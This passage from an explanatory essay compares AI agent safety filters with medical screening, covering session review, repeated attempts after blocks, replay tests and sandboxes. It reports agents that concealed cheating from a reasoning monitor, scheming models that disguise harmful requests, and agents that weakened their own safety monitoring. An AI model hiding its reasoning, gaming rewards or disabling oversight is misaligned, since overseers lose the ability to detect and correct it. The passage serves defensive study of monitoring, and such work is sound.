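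Reviewing whole sessions instead of individual actions changes the prevalence of harm but doesn't automatically save work. If the company's 10,000 daily actions come from 200 sessions of 50 actions each, and the 10 harmful ones are in different sessions, 5% of sessions contain harm, compared with 0.1% of actions. Suppose a session filter clears 190 sessions a day and misses one harmful one. People would have to check about 570 cleared sessions for a 95% chance of finding a miss, instead of about 28,500 separate actions. But 570 sessions contain 28,500 actions, so people save work only by reading each session's context once.

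The better reason to review whole sessions is that people can recognise harm they couldn't see in separate actions. But a verdict on a session comes too late to stop its early steps, so the company still needs a filter that can block individual actions.

### Agents that respond to oversight

An AI agent receives the filter's verdict and can then try something else, whereas a tumour doesn't change shape in response to what screening software misses. The agent's reason is often harmless, such as finishing its task. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but its long-running model often kept trying.

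A filter's published sensitivity is less reassuring when an agent can try repeatedly. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, it will block three harmful attempts in a row only 73% of the time. The other 27% of the time, an attempt will go ahead before Claude Code's limit of three consecutive blocks brings in a person. In practice, attempts at the same goal resemble each other, so the filter may block them all or miss the first.

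Training that rewards agents for completing tasks may shift them towards the kinds of harmful action that the filter tends to miss. The filter's sensitivity would then fall even though the filter hasn't changed, as it does when a test set contains a larger share of subtle cases.

Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues that penalised agents during training when a monitor found cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. For this reason, Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of the training signal.

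The hardest case is scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming". A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless. Tests on ordinary mistakes can't show how a filter would perform against such a model, because those mistakes weren't deliberately hidden.

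In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Zanolini explains that research designs that assume a hostile agent also reserve scarce human review for the most suspicious actions.

### What software makes possible

A company can also test a filter in a way that medical researchers can't, by restoring an agent's working environment and running the task again with a different filter. Researchers can run new software on a woman's old mammogram, but they can't repeat the following two years to see what earlier treatment would have achieved.

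OpenAI did this with a small set of cases in which its long-running model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. The replays were inexact because the model didn't always repeat the same action and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment perfectly.

A sandbox can also provide a better reference standard than a reviewer's opinion. For example, the company can run a database command on a copy of the database and count the rows it deletes. The test doesn't show whether the user wanted those rows deleted, and it may miss effects on connected systems.

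Companies can also make some harm reversible, for example by keeping backups. If deleted data stays recoverable for 30 days, a company can still catch a mistaken deletion, much as a patient's next screening can catch a disease the last one missed. The company has a much better chance of undoing the damage.

False alarms usually do less harm with agents than with patients, since a blocked agent can try another way, while a healthy woman has to come back for more tests. A company can also forbid a whole category of actions, but a hospital can't prevent a type of tumour from appearing.

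Tests of agents can also be much larger and faster. The Córdoba trial took 22 months to screen 31,301 women. Vaid's experiments used 20,111 agents, and in some of the experiments the groups differed only in the label on an otherwise identical cheat. Routine monitoring can be even larger. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's internal system reviews tens of millions of agent interactions.

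With that capacity, a company can run the roughly 3,000 harmful test cases needed to show 99.9% sensitivity, but it still has to make them realistic and varied.
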